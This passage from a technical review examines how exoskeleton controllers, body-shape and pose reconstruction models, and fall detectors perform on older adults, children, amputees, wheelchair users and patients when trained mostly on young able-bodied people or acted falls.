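The researchers trained the network on 15 people and tested it on ten, always excluding the test person's data from training. Across 28 activities, including running, lunging and lifting weights, the average R² was 0.83. In the ten activities where they measured effort, the powered device reduced wearers' energy use or joint work by 5 to 20% compared with the unpowered device. On level ground, though, people used more energy with the powered device than with no device, probably because it weighs about 7 kilograms.

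All the participants were able-bodied, and their average age was between 22 and 24 in each of the study's three phases. The results therefore show how well the method works on new people who are also young and able-bodied.

### What an error does to the wearer

When an exoskeleton's network makes a mistake, the motor may push too hard, too weakly or at the wrong time, whereas an activity recogniser that mistakes walking for standing only puts a wrong entry in the user's log. Zhang, Divekar and colleagues (2026), in *Versatile Exoskeleton Control Supports Elderly Joint Energetics During Hip-Intensive Tasks*, warn that mistimed or excessive torque can disturb balance and make a fall more likely. They are particularly concerned about walking downstairs, when the hip needs little help and older adults often fall.

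Scaling down the estimated moment makes errors in its size less dangerous. In Molinaro and colleagues' tests of walking, running and stairs, the typical error at the hip was 0.15 Nm per kilogram. For the 70-kilogram person, an overestimate of that size is 10.5 Nm, but after scaling it adds only 2.1 Nm to the exoskeleton's torque. The 15 Nm limit also prevents very large torques, but not badly timed ones. A torque that straightens the hip helps the leg carry the body early in stance, but late in the swing phase it could bring the foot down too early.

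One error can also lead to others, because the motor's push changes how the leg moves, which changes the sensor signals used for the next estimate. Tests on stored recordings can't reveal this, so the researchers measured accuracy while the device was assisting people. Large errors were uncommon, but they could be more frequent for a person with an unusual gait.

Even with accurate estimates, the controller's settings may suit some people better than others. The total delay of 125 milliseconds at the hip is 11% of a 1.1-second gait cycle but 8% of a 1.6-second one, so a slow walker gets the push at a different point in the stride. Molinaro and colleagues acknowledge that their settings may not be best for people who aren't young and able-bodied.

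### Joint angles in young adults, older adults and patients

Toyoshima and colleagues tested their pelvis sensor on three groups: young adults, healthy older adults, and patients due to have a hip replaced the next day because of osteoarthritis. They trained separate networks on each group and another set on all three groups combined, and always tested on people left out of training. The table gives the mean absolute error, averaged over the hips, knees and ankles.

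| Group | Average age | Trained on own group | Trained on all groups | People whose error fell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Young adults | 22 | 4.43° | 4.21° | 10 of 17 |
| Older adults | 73 | 4.29° | 4.04° | 16 of 20 |
| Patients | 76 | 5.08° | 4.91° | 7 of 14 |

Training on everyone reduced the median error by 0.35° in young adults, 0.23° in older adults and 0.35° in patients. Only the improvement in older adults was statistically significant.

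The patients' errors varied more when the network had learned from all three groups than when it had learned only from other patients. The middle half of the errors spanned 1.41° rather than 0.63°. One patient's error fell from 8.0° to 6.5°, while another's rose from 6.3° to 7.3°. For the second patient, the correlation between estimated and measured angles also dropped from 0.82 to 0.63, so the estimates followed the shape of the movement less closely. Toyoshima and colleagues conclude that clinicians should check the model on each patient before relying on it.

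They attribute the improvement in older adults to the greater variety of movement in the combined training data. But each combined network also learned from more people, about 31 compared with about 12 for each network trained only on older adults. Adding another 19 older adults instead might have helped as much or more.

The experiment doesn't measure a generalisation gap, because the researchers never trained a network only on young adults and then tested it on the patients or the older adults. The patients' higher error came from networks trained on only about eight other patients at a time. The patients also walked at only one speed, which should have made their joint angles easier to estimate than the other groups'.

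Errors in degrees are hard to compare between groups. When the model was trained on the same age group it was tested on, the hip error was 5.3° for young adults and 4.0° for older adults, yet the correlation was slightly higher for young adults. Young people tend to make larger movements, which leave room for larger errors. The reference angles came from eight other inertial sensors instead of cameras, so some of the error may come from the reference system.

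The combined networks' estimates of knee angle were off by an average of 5.0° in older adults and 6.0° in patients. That is about the same as the difference in knee bend that Gladfelter and colleagues found between older and younger adults. Averaging over many strides would remove random errors, but not an error that recurs in every stride because the person moves differently from the people in the training set.

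### Knee motion from a sensor in the shoe

In *Adapting Young Adults’ In-Shoe Motion Sensor Gait Models for Knee Evaluation*, Huang, Fukushi and colleagues (2025) tested existing models of young adults' gait on 20 healthy older adults and 44 older people with knee osteoarthritis. The models use foot motion and details such as height and weight to estimate eight measures of knee movement, including how far and how smoothly the knee bends. They are simple linear formulas that can run on a small device.

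The 66 people in the training data had an average age of 44.5, with a standard deviation of 15.9, so they weren't all young, despite the paper's title. The healthy older adults averaged 69 and the patients 71.

The estimates followed the trends in the true values, with correlations from 0.38 to 0.69 across the eight measures. For six of the measures, the models detected the difference between healthy people and patients. The absolute values were much less accurate. Huang and colleagues assessed these with the intraclass correlation, which, unlike an ordinary correlation, falls when estimates are consistently too high or too low. It ranged from 0.17 to 0.44. By the guideline they used, agreement was poor for seven measures and fair for one.

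This doesn't show that age or osteoarthritis made the models inaccurate. The original researchers measured knee angles with trousers containing inertial sensors, while Huang and colleagues used cameras and markers. The two systems calculate angles and detect steps differently, which could produce a constant offset even in the same person.

The correlations suggesting that the models followed real trends in the knee may partly reflect walking speed. Patients walked at 0.88 metres a second and healthy people at 1.24, and a shoe sensor can measure speed and stride length well. The researchers calculated the correlations over both groups together, so a model could have scored fairly well by giving slow walkers lower values. Correlations within each group, or among people walking at similar speeds, would better test whether a model can follow changes in one patient's knee.

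### Speeds missing from the training data

Slow walking can make a model less accurate even if the people are young and healthy. *Effect of Gait Speed on Trajectory Prediction Using Deep Learning Models* (Kolaghassi, Marcelli and Sirlantzis, 2023) used recordings of 22 able-bodied adults, average age 21, walking on a treadmill at 28 speeds. The networks predicted the next reading from one second of joint angles, as an exoskeleton might do to anticipate its wearer's movements. A network could continue predicting for a further second by using its own predictions as input.

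| Speeds in training | Speeds in testing | Change in error, next reading | Change in error, over one second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medium and fast | Slow | +44% | +91% |
| Slow and medium | Fast | +66% | +54% |
| Slow and fast | Medium | −3% | −10% |

Each change compares a network's error at speeds left out of its training with its error at speeds it had trained on. The networks could handle missing speeds in the middle of the range but did badly beyond either end. "Slow" meant 0.5 to 1.0 metres a second, and Kolaghassi and colleagues cite a range of 0.08 to 1.05 for adults after a stroke. A model trained on healthy people at normal speeds could therefore fail on stroke patients partly because they walk slowly.

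Networks that estimate moments have a similar weakness. Molinaro, Kang and Young (2024), in *Estimating human joint moments unifies exoskeleton control, reducing user effort*, tested an earlier, hip-only exoskeleton on able-bodied people at 35 combinations of speed, slope and stair height. Leaving a condition out of the training data raised the error significantly for only three conditions, all at the extremes. R² didn't change significantly, so they think the network still got the shape of the moment right but got its size wrong.

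Engineers can fill part of this gap cheaply by asking healthy volunteers to walk very slowly. But data from these volunteers won't teach a network how stroke patients move. Kettlety and colleagues found that speed alone doesn't explain the differences in the patients' gait.

### Ankle torque after a stroke

Weigend and colleagues combined 12,710 strides from six healthy adults (average age 29) with 1,334 strides from four stroke survivors (average age 55). They first trained a network on the healthy adults' strides (pretraining), then continued training it on the stroke survivors' strides (fine-tuning). In a leave-one-subject-out test, they trained each network on data from three survivors and tested it on the fourth.

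The network used sensors on the thigh, shin and foot of the weaker leg to estimate the ankle moment. One version estimated only the moment, while another also detected whether the foot was on the ground. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of R² across the four survivors.

| Network's outputs | Stroke data only | Pretrained on healthy data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ankle moment | 0.65 ± 0.22 | 0.66 ± 0.10 |
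| Ankle moment and foot contact | 0.65 ± 0.16 | 0.74 ± 0.13 |

Pretraining raised R² by 0.09 in the version with two outputs but by only 0.01 in the other. Weigend and colleagues suggest that learning both tasks helped the network represent the gait cycle better. The larger gain could also be due to chance, given that there were four test subjects with so much variation between them.

The two sets of recordings differed in equipment as well as people. The stroke survivors wore an ankle exoskeleton that was assisting them, while the healthy volunteers wore only sensors, in slightly different positions. The researchers rotated the healthy data to make the sensor directions match. The results show how much pretraining helped, but not how badly a network trained only on healthy people would have done on the stroke survivors, because the researchers didn't test one.

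They then tried the pretrained two-output network in an exoskeleton worn by one stroke survivor on a treadmill. Over 159 strides at a comfortable speed, R² was 0.63. The network timed the two main peaks in the ankle moment to within about 2% of the gait cycle on average. It estimated the size of the push-off peak less accurately, with an average error of 0.24 Nm per kilogram, or 18 Nm for someone weighing 75 kilograms. Because the device supplied 20% of the estimated moment, that person's assistance would be off by 3.6 Nm.

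Weigend and colleagues weren't very worried about this error, because the controller can turn the assistance up or down. That would work if the error stayed much the same from stride to stride, but someone would have to find the right adjustment for each wearer. As a precaution, the participant wore a harness attached to the ceiling, which wouldn't be available at home. The controller also smoothed the estimates, which delayed them by about 36 milliseconds. The trial tested the accuracy of the estimates, not whether the assistance improved the participant's walking.

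This kind of control has another problem after a stroke, because a device that adds 20% of the wearer's own moment gives the least help to the weakest ankle. If a healthy ankle produces 100 Nm at push-off and a weak one produces 40 Nm, the motor adds 20 Nm to the first and 8 Nm to the second. Weigend and colleagues accept that a scaled copy of the estimated moment isn't the best assistance for people with weak ankles. The rule that turns the moment into a push would have to change even if the network were perfectly accurate.

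### Exoskeletons tested on older and impaired people

Molinaro and colleagues tested both of their 2024 controllers only on able-bodied people. Weigend and colleagues tried the same kind of control on one stroke survivor. Other researchers have used different methods for older or impaired wearers. Zhang and colleagues built a hip exoskeleton for older adults that doesn't use a trained network. Its motors imitate springs, pushing harder the further the hip is from a chosen angle, and the controller adjusts the push according to the joint's speed. The controller also reduces the torque that straightens the hip when the angle between the thighs at heel strike suggests that the wearer is going downhill or downstairs.

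Eight older adults used the device to walk on level ground, climb a ramp and stairs, and stand up from a chair. The assistance reduced the positive work done by their own hip muscles by 25% and the work done by the whole leg by 9%. This is encouraging because older adults' hips already do more of the work of walking, but eight people can't represent the range from fit to frail.

Zhang and colleagues object to networks trained on healthy people because their behavior is hard to predict when the wearer's gait wasn't in the training data. Engineers can inspect a spring-based rule and limit its torque in situations they know are risky. But they have to anticipate those situations, whereas Molinaro and colleagues' network also handled many movements that nobody had written rules for. The studies discussed here don't compare the two approaches on the same older adults, so they don't show which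 is safer or more helpful for them.

Control based on joint moments can work for people with impairments when sensors measure more of what the controller needs. *Exoskeleton gait training on real-world terrain improves spatiotemporal performance in cerebral palsy* describes an ankle device that estimates the wearer's ankle moment from force sensors under the foot and applies torque in proportion to it.

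The device in the cerebral palsy study measures the force under the foot directly, so it relies less on a learned relationship between motion and force. Molinaro and colleagues report that this type of controller has reduced the energy needed for walking in both people with cerebral palsy and unimpaired people. This type of controller is harder to extend to the knee and hip, where the relationship between foot force and joint moment is more complicated.

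Recent work on learned controllers has made more progress with new devices than with new groups of people. *Design and Validation of a Robotic Knee Exoskeleton* (2026) reports tests on seven healthy young adults doing squats, and cautions that the results may not extend to patients. *A Unified Kinematic Representation Enables Reusable Biological Joint Moment Estimation* (2026) describes a network that estimates moments from joint angles and their rates of change, whichever device supplies them. The researchers trained it entirely on public datasets. Its typical error was 0.15 to 0.19 Nm per kilogram on two exoskeletons and a set of inertial sensors, close to the 0.142 of Molinaro, Kang and Young's purpose-trained hip network. Engineers could also train such a network on existing motion-capture recordings of older adults and patients, who would not have to wear an exoskeleton.

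## Reconstructing bodies and poses from images

Video can record people who can't wear sensors or travel to a laboratory. But a single camera shows only one side of the body and doesn't measure distance. Most systems fill in the rest using a model of what human bodies look like, built from data on particular people.

### How a parametric body model works

A parametric body model turns a short list of numbers into a three-dimensional body surface. The most widely used is SMPL, which Keller, Werling and colleagues (2025), in *From Skin to Skeleton*, describe. It builds a body as follows:

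1. It starts with a template, a mesh of 6,890 points joined into the surface of a body.
2. It adds a weighted sum of shape directions. Each direction lists how far every point moves, for example as a body gets taller or heavier. With template T, directions S and weights β, the new shape is T + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + … + β₁₀S₁₀.
3. It calculates where the joints lie in a body of that shape.
4. It rotates the joints, using 72 pose numbers, and the points on the surface move with the nearby bones.

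In human mesh recovery, a neural network looks at an image and estimates the shape weights, the pose numbers and the camera's view.

The shape directions are the main ways in which a set of scanned bodies differ. SMPL's come from CAESAR, a project that scanned fewer than 5,000 people in the early 2000s. *Human Mesh Modeling for Anny Body* (Brégier, Fiche and colleagues, 2025) notes that they were aged 18 to 65 and came from the United States, the Netherlands and Italy. Random bodies drawn from SMPL-X, a later version with detailed hands and faces, average 1.72 metres tall. The worldwide averages for 19-year-olds in 2019 were about 1.59 metres for women and 1.71 for men.

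A system can output only the bodies that these directions can produce. If the template is 1.75 metres tall and one direction adds 7 centimetres per unit, a child of 1.05 metres would need a weight of −10. That is far outside the range of the scanned adults, and it would produce a shrunken adult rather than a body with a child's proportions. No combination of weights can remove a leg, because the template has four limbs.

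SMPL also simplifies how bodies move. Keller and colleagues point out that it treats every joint as a ball joint, so its knee can turn in any direction, and that its joints don't quite line up with the anatomical ones. They fitted a more realistic skeleton inside the SMPL surface, which should help with calculating joint moments. But their model keeps SMPL's shape directions, so it has the same limits on body shape.

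### A nearby child or a distant adult

A person's height in an image is proportional to their real height divided by their distance from the camera. A 1-metre child standing 4 metres away therefore looks as tall as a 1.75-metre adult standing 7 metres away (1/4 = 1.75/7). *Anny-Fit* (Bravo-Sánchez, Armando and colleagues, 2026) explains that many systems avoid this ambiguity by assuming everyone is an adult. Such a system would place the child 3 metres too far away and make every part of the child's body 1.75 times its real length.

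If the system made this mistake but got the pose right, the child's joint angles, cadence and step length as a share of leg length would still be correct. Walking speed in metres per second would be 75% too high. The body's volume, and any estimate of mass based on it, would be about 5.4 times too large (1.75³). An error in shape or size therefore harms clothes sizing, estimates of joint load and a robot's judgement of how close a child is. An error in motion, such as a knee that bends too little, harms gait analysis, rehabilitation and activity recognition, even if the body is the right size.

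### Children's heights and joint positions

One way to model children is to blend an adult template with an infant one, as αT_child + (1 − α)T_adult, where α sets the mix. Chatzichristodoulou, Efthymiou and colleagues (2025) used this approach in AionHMR, the system presented in *Age-Inclusive 3D Human Mesh Recovery for Action-Preserving Data Anonymization*. They first fitted the blended model to images of children by slow, repeated adjustment, then trained a fast network on the fits. They compared AionHMR with BEV, an earlier method for all ages, and with systems trained on adults, including HMR2.0.

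| Method | Average height, infants | Average height, children aged 6 to 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HMR2.0 (adult-trained) | 1.71 m | 1.72 m |
| BEV | 1.25 m | 1.53 m |
| AionHMR | 0.70 m | 1.46 m |
| Reference | 0.60 m (the team's own fits) | 1.33 m (measured) |

HMR2.0 reconstructed babies as tall as adults. AionHMR came much closer, but the reference for the infants came from the same fitting process that produced its training data, so some of the agreement is built in. The measured heights of the older children are a fairer test. AionHMR made these children 13 centimetres too tall on average and BEV 20 centimetres. (The paper's separate table of height errors implies a reference of about 1.18 metres for these children, which would make both errors about 15 centimetres larger.)

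On two other datasets, the comparison with BEV depends on the measure. In Relative Human, which includes people of all ages, AionHMR overestimated height by 2% on average and BEV by 12.5%, but BEV's average error in metres was smaller. In ChildPlay, AionHMR overestimated height by 46% and BEV by 43%. Because overestimates and underestimates cancel in these averages, they show bias better than accuracy for individual children.

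The adult-trained HMR2.0 did better on joint positions. The table gives the average distance between estimated and reference joints.

| Method | Infants | ChildPlay | Children aged 6 to 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HMR2.0 | 55 mm | 237 mm | 252 mm |
| AionHMR | 255 mm | 283 mm | 260 mm |
| BEV | 453 mm | 424 mm | 380 mm |

The joints of a 1.71-metre body can't be within 55 millimetres, on average, of a baby's, so this score must largely ignore size. HMR2.0 seems to have got the babies' poses roughly right but their size badly wrong. The comparison may overstate its accuracy, though, because the team's fitting process starts from poses estimated by the software that includes HMR2.0.

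HMR2.0 also placed joints more accurately than AionHMR in the 2D image on all five datasets tested. For infants, 79% of HMR2.0's joints were close enough to count as correct, compared with 67% of AionHMR's. An adult-sized body can match a baby's outline quite well if the system places it far enough from the camera. Someone who only wants to know whether a child is waving could therefore reasonably choose the adult-trained HMR2.0.

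### Anny, a body model for all ages

Blending two templates still leaves the model with shape directions learned from adults. Brégier and colleagues built their model, Anny, without scans. It uses 1,136 variations of a body that artists made for MakeHuman, free software for designing characters. Users set values from 0 to 1 for age, gender, height, weight, muscle and other traits, and the model interpolates between the artists' shapes. For instance, an age value of 0.5 gives an equal mix of the "child" shape, which sits at 1/3 on the age scale, and the "young" shape, which sits at 2/3.

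The artists' shapes don't show how common each kind of body is. To generate realistic populations, Brégier and colleagues adjusted the distribution of Anny's settings to match the average and standard deviation of height and BMI at each age in the World Health Organization's child growth standards. Those standards don't cover old people, so Anny's older bodies rest mainly on the artists' ideas of ageing. The researchers warn that Anny's settings encode the artists' stereotypes.

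Anny fits adults slightly less well than SMPL-X, a model made from adult scans. Across 400 adult scans, Anny's average distance from the scanned surface was 2.5 millimetres, compared with 1.9 for SMPL-X. SMPL-X also captured the skin folds of people with a high BMI better. Anny fitted children more closely, at 2.0 millimetres compared with 3.2 for SMPL-X, but there were only three scans of children.

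The researchers then trained the same network to output different body models, using computer-generated images of adults and children. The average error over the body surface for children was 99.5 millimetres with SMPL-X, 80.8 with SMPL-X plus an infant template, and 79.0 with Anny. Most of the gain came from allowing child-shaped bodies, and little of it was specific to Anny. Training first on 780,000 generated images of varied Anny bodies reduced the error to 69.3 millimetres.

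### What Anny-Fit added

Real photographs of children with known body shapes are scarce, partly because of privacy concerns. Bravo-Sánchez and colleagues therefore built Anny-Fit, which estimates body shapes from ordinary photographs. It starts with another system's reconstruction of the bodies. An AI model that can answer questions about images assigns each person to one of six age groups, from baby to senior, and a second model estimates how far away each person is. Anny-Fit then adjusts all the bodies together until they match the joints in the image, the age groups and the order of people from nearest to farthest.

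The team ran Anny-Fit on 30,000 photographs and added the results to the training data of a network previously trained only on generated images. They tested the network on Relative Human.

| Measure | Generated images only | With Anny-Fit's results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joints placed correctly in the image | 62.7% | 70.2% |
| Depth order correct, everyone | 63.4% | 68.7% |
| Depth order correct, babies | 44.2% | 57.5% |
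| F1 score for age group | 0.24 | 0.43 |

Fits from an earlier, adult-only method made results on this dataset worse, so more photographs alone don't explain the improvement. On a dataset of adults, both sets of fits helped about equally, reducing the joint error from 91.5 millimetres to about 80.

The age F1 score of 0.43 is still low. Anny-Fit also depends on its initial estimate of age, which was much less reliable for teenagers than for adults. Its typical failures include badly posed legs, which would matter in studies of walking.

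### People with limb loss

Many systems first mark keypoints, such as the knees and ankles, in the image. The usual labelling scheme can't record that a joint doesn't exist, so models trained on it predict a position for it anyway. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Unified 2D Pose Estimation across Intact, Residual and Prosthetic Limbs*, found that prosthetic elbows made up only 0.19% of labelled elbows even in a dataset designed to include people with limb loss. They labelled each joint as biological, prosthetic or absent and added generated images of the rare cases. Their best network correctly identified 92% of prosthetic joints and 86% of absent ones.

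*PosePipe* (2022), which describes a set of video tools for clinical research, reports that keypoint detection failed mainly on people with amputations, especially amputations high on the limb or on both sides. *Diffusion Models Enable Zero-Shot Pose Estimation for Lower-Limb Prosthetic Users* (2023) compares two legs of the same person and finds that errors from the popular program OpenPose were about twice as large on the prosthetic leg as on the intact one. The camera, clothing and walking speed were the same for both legs, so they can't explain the difference.

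Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Prosthesis-Aware 3D Human Pose Estimation*, tested three-dimensional pose estimation methods on six people who use running blades. Counting only the joints that each person has, the best method, SAM 3D Body, had an average error of 78 millimetres. AJAHR, a method designed to recognise amputations, had an average error of 125 millimetres, partly because it mistook natural limbs hidden from view for missing ones.

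| SAM 3D Body's joint error | One leg amputated (4 people) | Both legs amputated (2 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measured from the pelvis | 60–83 mm | 83 and 102 mm |
| After also correcting size and orientation | 43–56 mm | 48 and 55 mm |

Wen and colleagues attribute the larger errors in the last column to the loss of both legs. But the difference almost disappears after the correction, so the method seems to have misjudged these two people's size or orientation more than their pose. They were also the only teenagers in the study and may have been smaller. The study has no comparison group without amputations, so it doesn't measure a generalisation gap.

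SAM 3D Body drew a natural leg where the blade should be. The result might still be useful to a coach studying the person's arms and trunk, but it can't show how the blade bends or where it meets the ground.

### Wheelchair users

*WheelPose* (2024) tested a standard detector on 2,464 images of wheelchair users from 84 YouTube videos. The detector scored 63 out of 100 for locating keypoints and 35 for drawing a box around the person. After further training on 70,000 generated images of wheelchair users, the scores rose to 68 and 69. Training instead on generated images of able-bodied people lowered the original scores to 53 and 31, so the content of the images mattered.

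The retrained detector found 76% more ankles but 19% fewer hips, probably because the chair hides the hips. That would be a disadvantage when measuring how far someone leans forward, since the angle of the trunk depends on where the hips are.

*SAFER-Activities* (2026) also tested several models on images of wheelchair users, and all of them performed worst on the knees, ankles and head. Neither study reports the same test on matched images of people without wheelchairs, so the size of the performance gap between the two groups is unknown.

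### High body mass and pregnancy

No published test seems to compare the accuracy of ordinary video motion capture in people with high and normal body mass. *Human Body Measurement Estimation with Adversarial Augmentation* (2022) states that fashion datasets contain mostly thin, tall people, because the photographs are of models and celebrities, and that networks trained on them tend to make larger errors for other builds. Those errors concern body shape, and are little evidence of whether estimated knee angles are right.

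*Obesity-Specific Considerations for Assessing Gait* (Rekant, Rothenberger and Chambers, 2024) is the nearest test of motion, but it compared inertial sensors, not video, with markers in ten adults with obesity. A video study would also need a reliable reference measurement, since soft tissue makes markers less accurate in heavier people.

Validation studies of markerless systems often test a narrow range of people. *Markerless motion capture estimates of lower extremity kinematics and kinetics* (Song, Hullfish and colleagues, 2023) compared video with markers in ten healthy people. *Concurrent Validation of a Multi-Camera Markerless Motion Capture System Against Inertial Sensors* (2026) also tested ten healthy people, and found that hip and knee angles from the two systems typically differed by less than 8°. Neither study shows how well the systems would work for someone whose abdomen hides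 the front of the hips.

No one seems to have published accuracy figures for reconstructing the shape or motion of pregnant women. Anny has a setting for the shape of a pregnant belly, so it can represent a pregnant body, but Brégier and colleagues report no test on images of pregnant women.

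## Fall detectors: acted falls against real falls

A fall detector raises an alarm when its wearer falls. *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system* (Aziz, Klenk and colleagues, 2017) reports that about half of older adults who fall can't get up without help, even when they are uninjured. A long wait on the floor can cause dehydration and muscle damage. The people who need a detector are mostly old and often ill, but engineers have built and tested most detectors using healthy young volunteers who fell onto a mat on purpose.

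### Why volunteers act the falls

About 30% of people over 65 fall at least once a year, which makes falls a serious health problem, but they are still too rare for a laboratory to wait for. *Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls* (Bagalà, Becker and colleagues, 2012) estimates that capturing 100 real falls would take about 100,000 days of wearing a sensor, or roughly 300 years. If the battery lasted ten days, someone would have to fit a sensor 10,000 times.

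Acted falls are much quicker to record than real ones. For *SisFall*, Sucerquia, López and Vargas-Bonilla (2017) had each young volunteer perform 15 types of fall five times, along with a range of everyday activities, in about three and a half hours. A doctor advised against letting the older participants fall, so only one of them did, a 60-year-old judo expert. The researchers also left out falls on stairs because they were too dangerous to act, although their survey had found them to be common.

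| Dataset | Who fell | Falls | Who recorded ordinary activities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SisFall | 23 people aged 19–30 and the judo expert | 1,798, acted | The same people and 14 others over 60 |
| KFall | 32 men, average age 25 | 2,346, acted | The same men, and later ten people with an average age of 81 |
| FallAllD | Volunteers in a laboratory (15 participants) | 35 types, acted | The same group |
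| FARSEEING | 92 people, average age 76 | 208, real | People at moderate to high risk of falling |

Yu, Jang and Xiong (2021) introduced KFall in *A Large-Scale Open Motion Dataset (KFall) and Benchmark Algorithms*. The volunteers fell onto a 15-centimetre mattress. Those who didn't know how to perform a fall could watch SisFall's instruction videos, so some of KFall's falls may be imitations of acted falls.

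FARSEEING is the main collection of real falls. Many of its participants had Parkinson's disease or other disorders that affect balance. Researchers outside the project have had access to only a small part of it, usually 22 or 23 falls.

### How acted falls differ from real ones

A volunteer knows that the fall is coming and that the landing will be soft, whereas someone who trips at home tries not to fall, perhaps by stepping, twisting or grabbing a table. Klenk and colleagues compared acted and real backward falls and, as Aziz and colleagues report, found much larger variations in acceleration in the real ones. They suspected that attempts to recover were part of the reason. Sucerquia and colleagues noticed that their young volunteers fell fast and did little to avoid the impact, while the judo expert always tried to cushion it.

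Real falls also happen among furniture. Of the 32 real falls Bagalà and colleagues collected, four ended on a bed or sofa, one ended against a desk, and in four the person hit a wall or locker before the floor. In FARSEEING, one person fell while changing a hip protector and hit the toilet, and another fell while bending down to fix a shoelace.

Acted falls also differ from real falls in their mix of causes. Five of SisFall's 15 fall types imitate fainting or falling asleep, and three imitate a slip. Earlier video research by Aziz and colleagues' laboratory found that collapse or loss of consciousness caused about 10% of falls in care homes, while slips caused only 3%. Shifting body weight wrongly was the most common cause, at 41%. For their own recordings, Aziz and colleagues therefore showed young volunteers videos of real care-home falls and trained them to copy what they saw.

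### Thirteen detectors and 29 real falls

Bagalà and colleagues were the first to systematically test published fall detectors on real falls. They tested 13 algorithms, all of which compared the signal from an accelerometer on the waist or trunk with fixed thresholds. A typical algorithm checks whether the total acceleration is high enough to indicate an impact, then whether the trunk is roughly horizontal about two seconds later. Some also check for a moment of near free fall before the impact, or a minimum speed of descent.

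Thirty of the 32 recorded falls came from patients with progressive supranuclear palsy, a brain disease that resembles Parkinson's, makes people fall often and affects about 5 people in 100,000. The researchers dropped three falls whose impact exceeded the sensor's range, which left 29. They tested for false alarms on 1,170 one-minute stretches in which participants were active.

On average, the algorithms detected 57% of the real falls and had a specificity of 83%. Developers had often reported 100% sensitivity and specificity on acted falls. During one day of recording from each of three patients, the algorithms raised between 3 and 85 false alarms.

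Two of the algorithms distort both averages. Their developers recommended setting the threshold according to the available falls, so Bagalà and colleagues set it low enough to catch all 29. At that setting, the two algorithms wrongly classified more than 80% of the active minutes as falls. The paper's other figures imply that the remaining 11 averaged 49% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The best of the 11 detected 83% of the falls and raised about five false alarms a day. In its developers' test, it had detected every acted fall and raised 0.6 false alarms a day.

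The thresholds missed some real falls, such as those onto a bed or against a wall, because the impacts were too weak. They also missed falls in which the trunk never became horizontal, as happened with the many people who landed on their knees or buttocks, or against a table or walker. Each extra check could reject a real fall, and the algorithms with the most checks were often among the least sensitive.

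Bagalà and colleagues suggest that their conclusions may apply to older people in general, though nine patients with one rare disease are weak support for that. Commercial devices have also done badly with other users. Aziz and colleagues describe a six-month trial in which a Philips pendant detected 17 of 89 falls among nursing-home residents and raised 111 false alarms. Palmerini, Klenk and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Using Machine Learning*, cite a device whose manufacturer reported a sensitivity of 94% on acted falls, but whose sensitivity on real falls was 25%.

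### Models trained on acted falls and tested on 150 real ones

Fixed thresholds are crude, and a model that learns from examples might cope better. In *Beyond Simulated Benchmarks*, Aderinola, D'Ascanio and colleagues (2026) trained six kinds of model on 465 acted falls by 14 people in FallAllD. They then tested them, without adjustment, on 150 real falls by 54 people in FARSEEING. The sensors were at the waist in one dataset and on the lower back in the other.

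Each model received three-second windows of total acceleration, starting one second apart. An alarm counted as correct if its window overlapped the period from 3 seconds before the impact to 20 seconds after it.

The methods differ in how they summarise the signal:

- Mantis is a large network that had already learned general patterns from many other kinds of time series.
- MiniRocket applies a large number of fixed filters.
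- QUANT records how the values are distributed within different parts of the window.
- WEASEL and MrSQM turn the signal into strings of symbols, a little like words.
- FallLM, which the researchers built themselves, also uses symbols but adds labels for the strongest impact. The main label is "low" below 1.8 g, "medium" up to 2.5 g and "high" above that, where 1 g is the acceleration due to gravity.

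The last column of the table shows the results when the researchers trained the same methods on real falls instead and tested them on people left out of training.

| Method | F1, acted falls | F1, real falls | Sensitivity, acted to real | Precision, acted to real | F1 on real falls after training on real falls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FallLM | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.97 to 0.67 | 0.59 to 0.68 | 0.64 |
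| QUANT | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.94 to 0.48 | 0.97 to 0.90 | 0.82 |
| MrSQM | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.97 to 0.67 | 0.91 to 0.42 | 0.66 |
| MiniRocket | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.99 to 0.36 | 0.93 to 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Mantis | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.99 to 0.37 | 0.97 to 0.79 | 0.83 |
| WEASEL | 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.95 to 0.24 | 0.95 to 0.85 | 0.81 |

Mantis did best on acted falls but missed 63% of the real ones. Like QUANT, MiniRocket and WEASEL, it lost much more sensitivity than precision. Aderinola and colleagues attribute this to the models having learned the particular shape of acted falls, so that they responded only to the real falls that looked most like them. Their alarms were usually right, but they missed most real falls. The exception, MrSQM, kept more of its sensitivity, but more than half of its alarms were false.

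A lower alarm threshold might catch some of the missed falls but cause more false alarms. A single F1 score can't show how much of the loss comes from a badly chosen threshold and how much from the model's inability to tell real falls from other movements.

FallLM's score dropped the least, from 0.74 on acted falls to 0.67 on real ones, and its precision rose. Aderinola and colleagues credit the impact labels, because 2.5 g means the same in any dataset. When they removed the labels, the score on real falls dropped to 0.42. Replacing the three broad impact levels with 12 narrow ones fitted to the acted falls gave 0.46. But FallLM's score also had less far to drop, since the model was already raising many false alarms on the acted data. Its lead over QUANT on real falls is smaller than the variation between the five groups of people in the test.

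FallLM's symbols can be read directly, which helps show what it learned. All 20 of its strongest signs of an acted fall included a high impact, but some of its strongest signs of a real fall had only a medium impact. This fits the idea that real falls are often softer, but the sensors may have exaggerated the difference. In 127 of the 143 FARSEEING falls that Palmerini and colleagues used, the sensor couldn't record more than 2 g along any one axis. A 4 g impact along one axis would appear as 2 g, which FallLM labels "medium". Aderinola and colleagues don't mention applying the same limit to the acted falls.

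### Training on real falls

After training on real falls, four of the six methods scored between 0.80 and 0.83. They trained on only about a quarter as many falls as FallAllD provides, so a larger training set can't explain the improvement. Scores were close to their peak after training on a few dozen real falls (25 to 50% of the 112 available). With only two, FallLM scored about 0.35 and Mantis 0.11.

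These results show that detectors tested on FARSEEING recordings do better when trained on FARSEEING recordings, but this may not be because the falls were real. The training and test recordings also came from the same kinds of patients and sensors.

Even after training on real falls, the models would raise too many false alarms for daily use. Each 20-minute test recording contained a fall, a far higher rate than in ordinary life. Mantis detected 89% of the falls with a precision of 0.78. Over 150 such recordings, that means about 38 false alarms in 50 hours, or one every 80 minutes.

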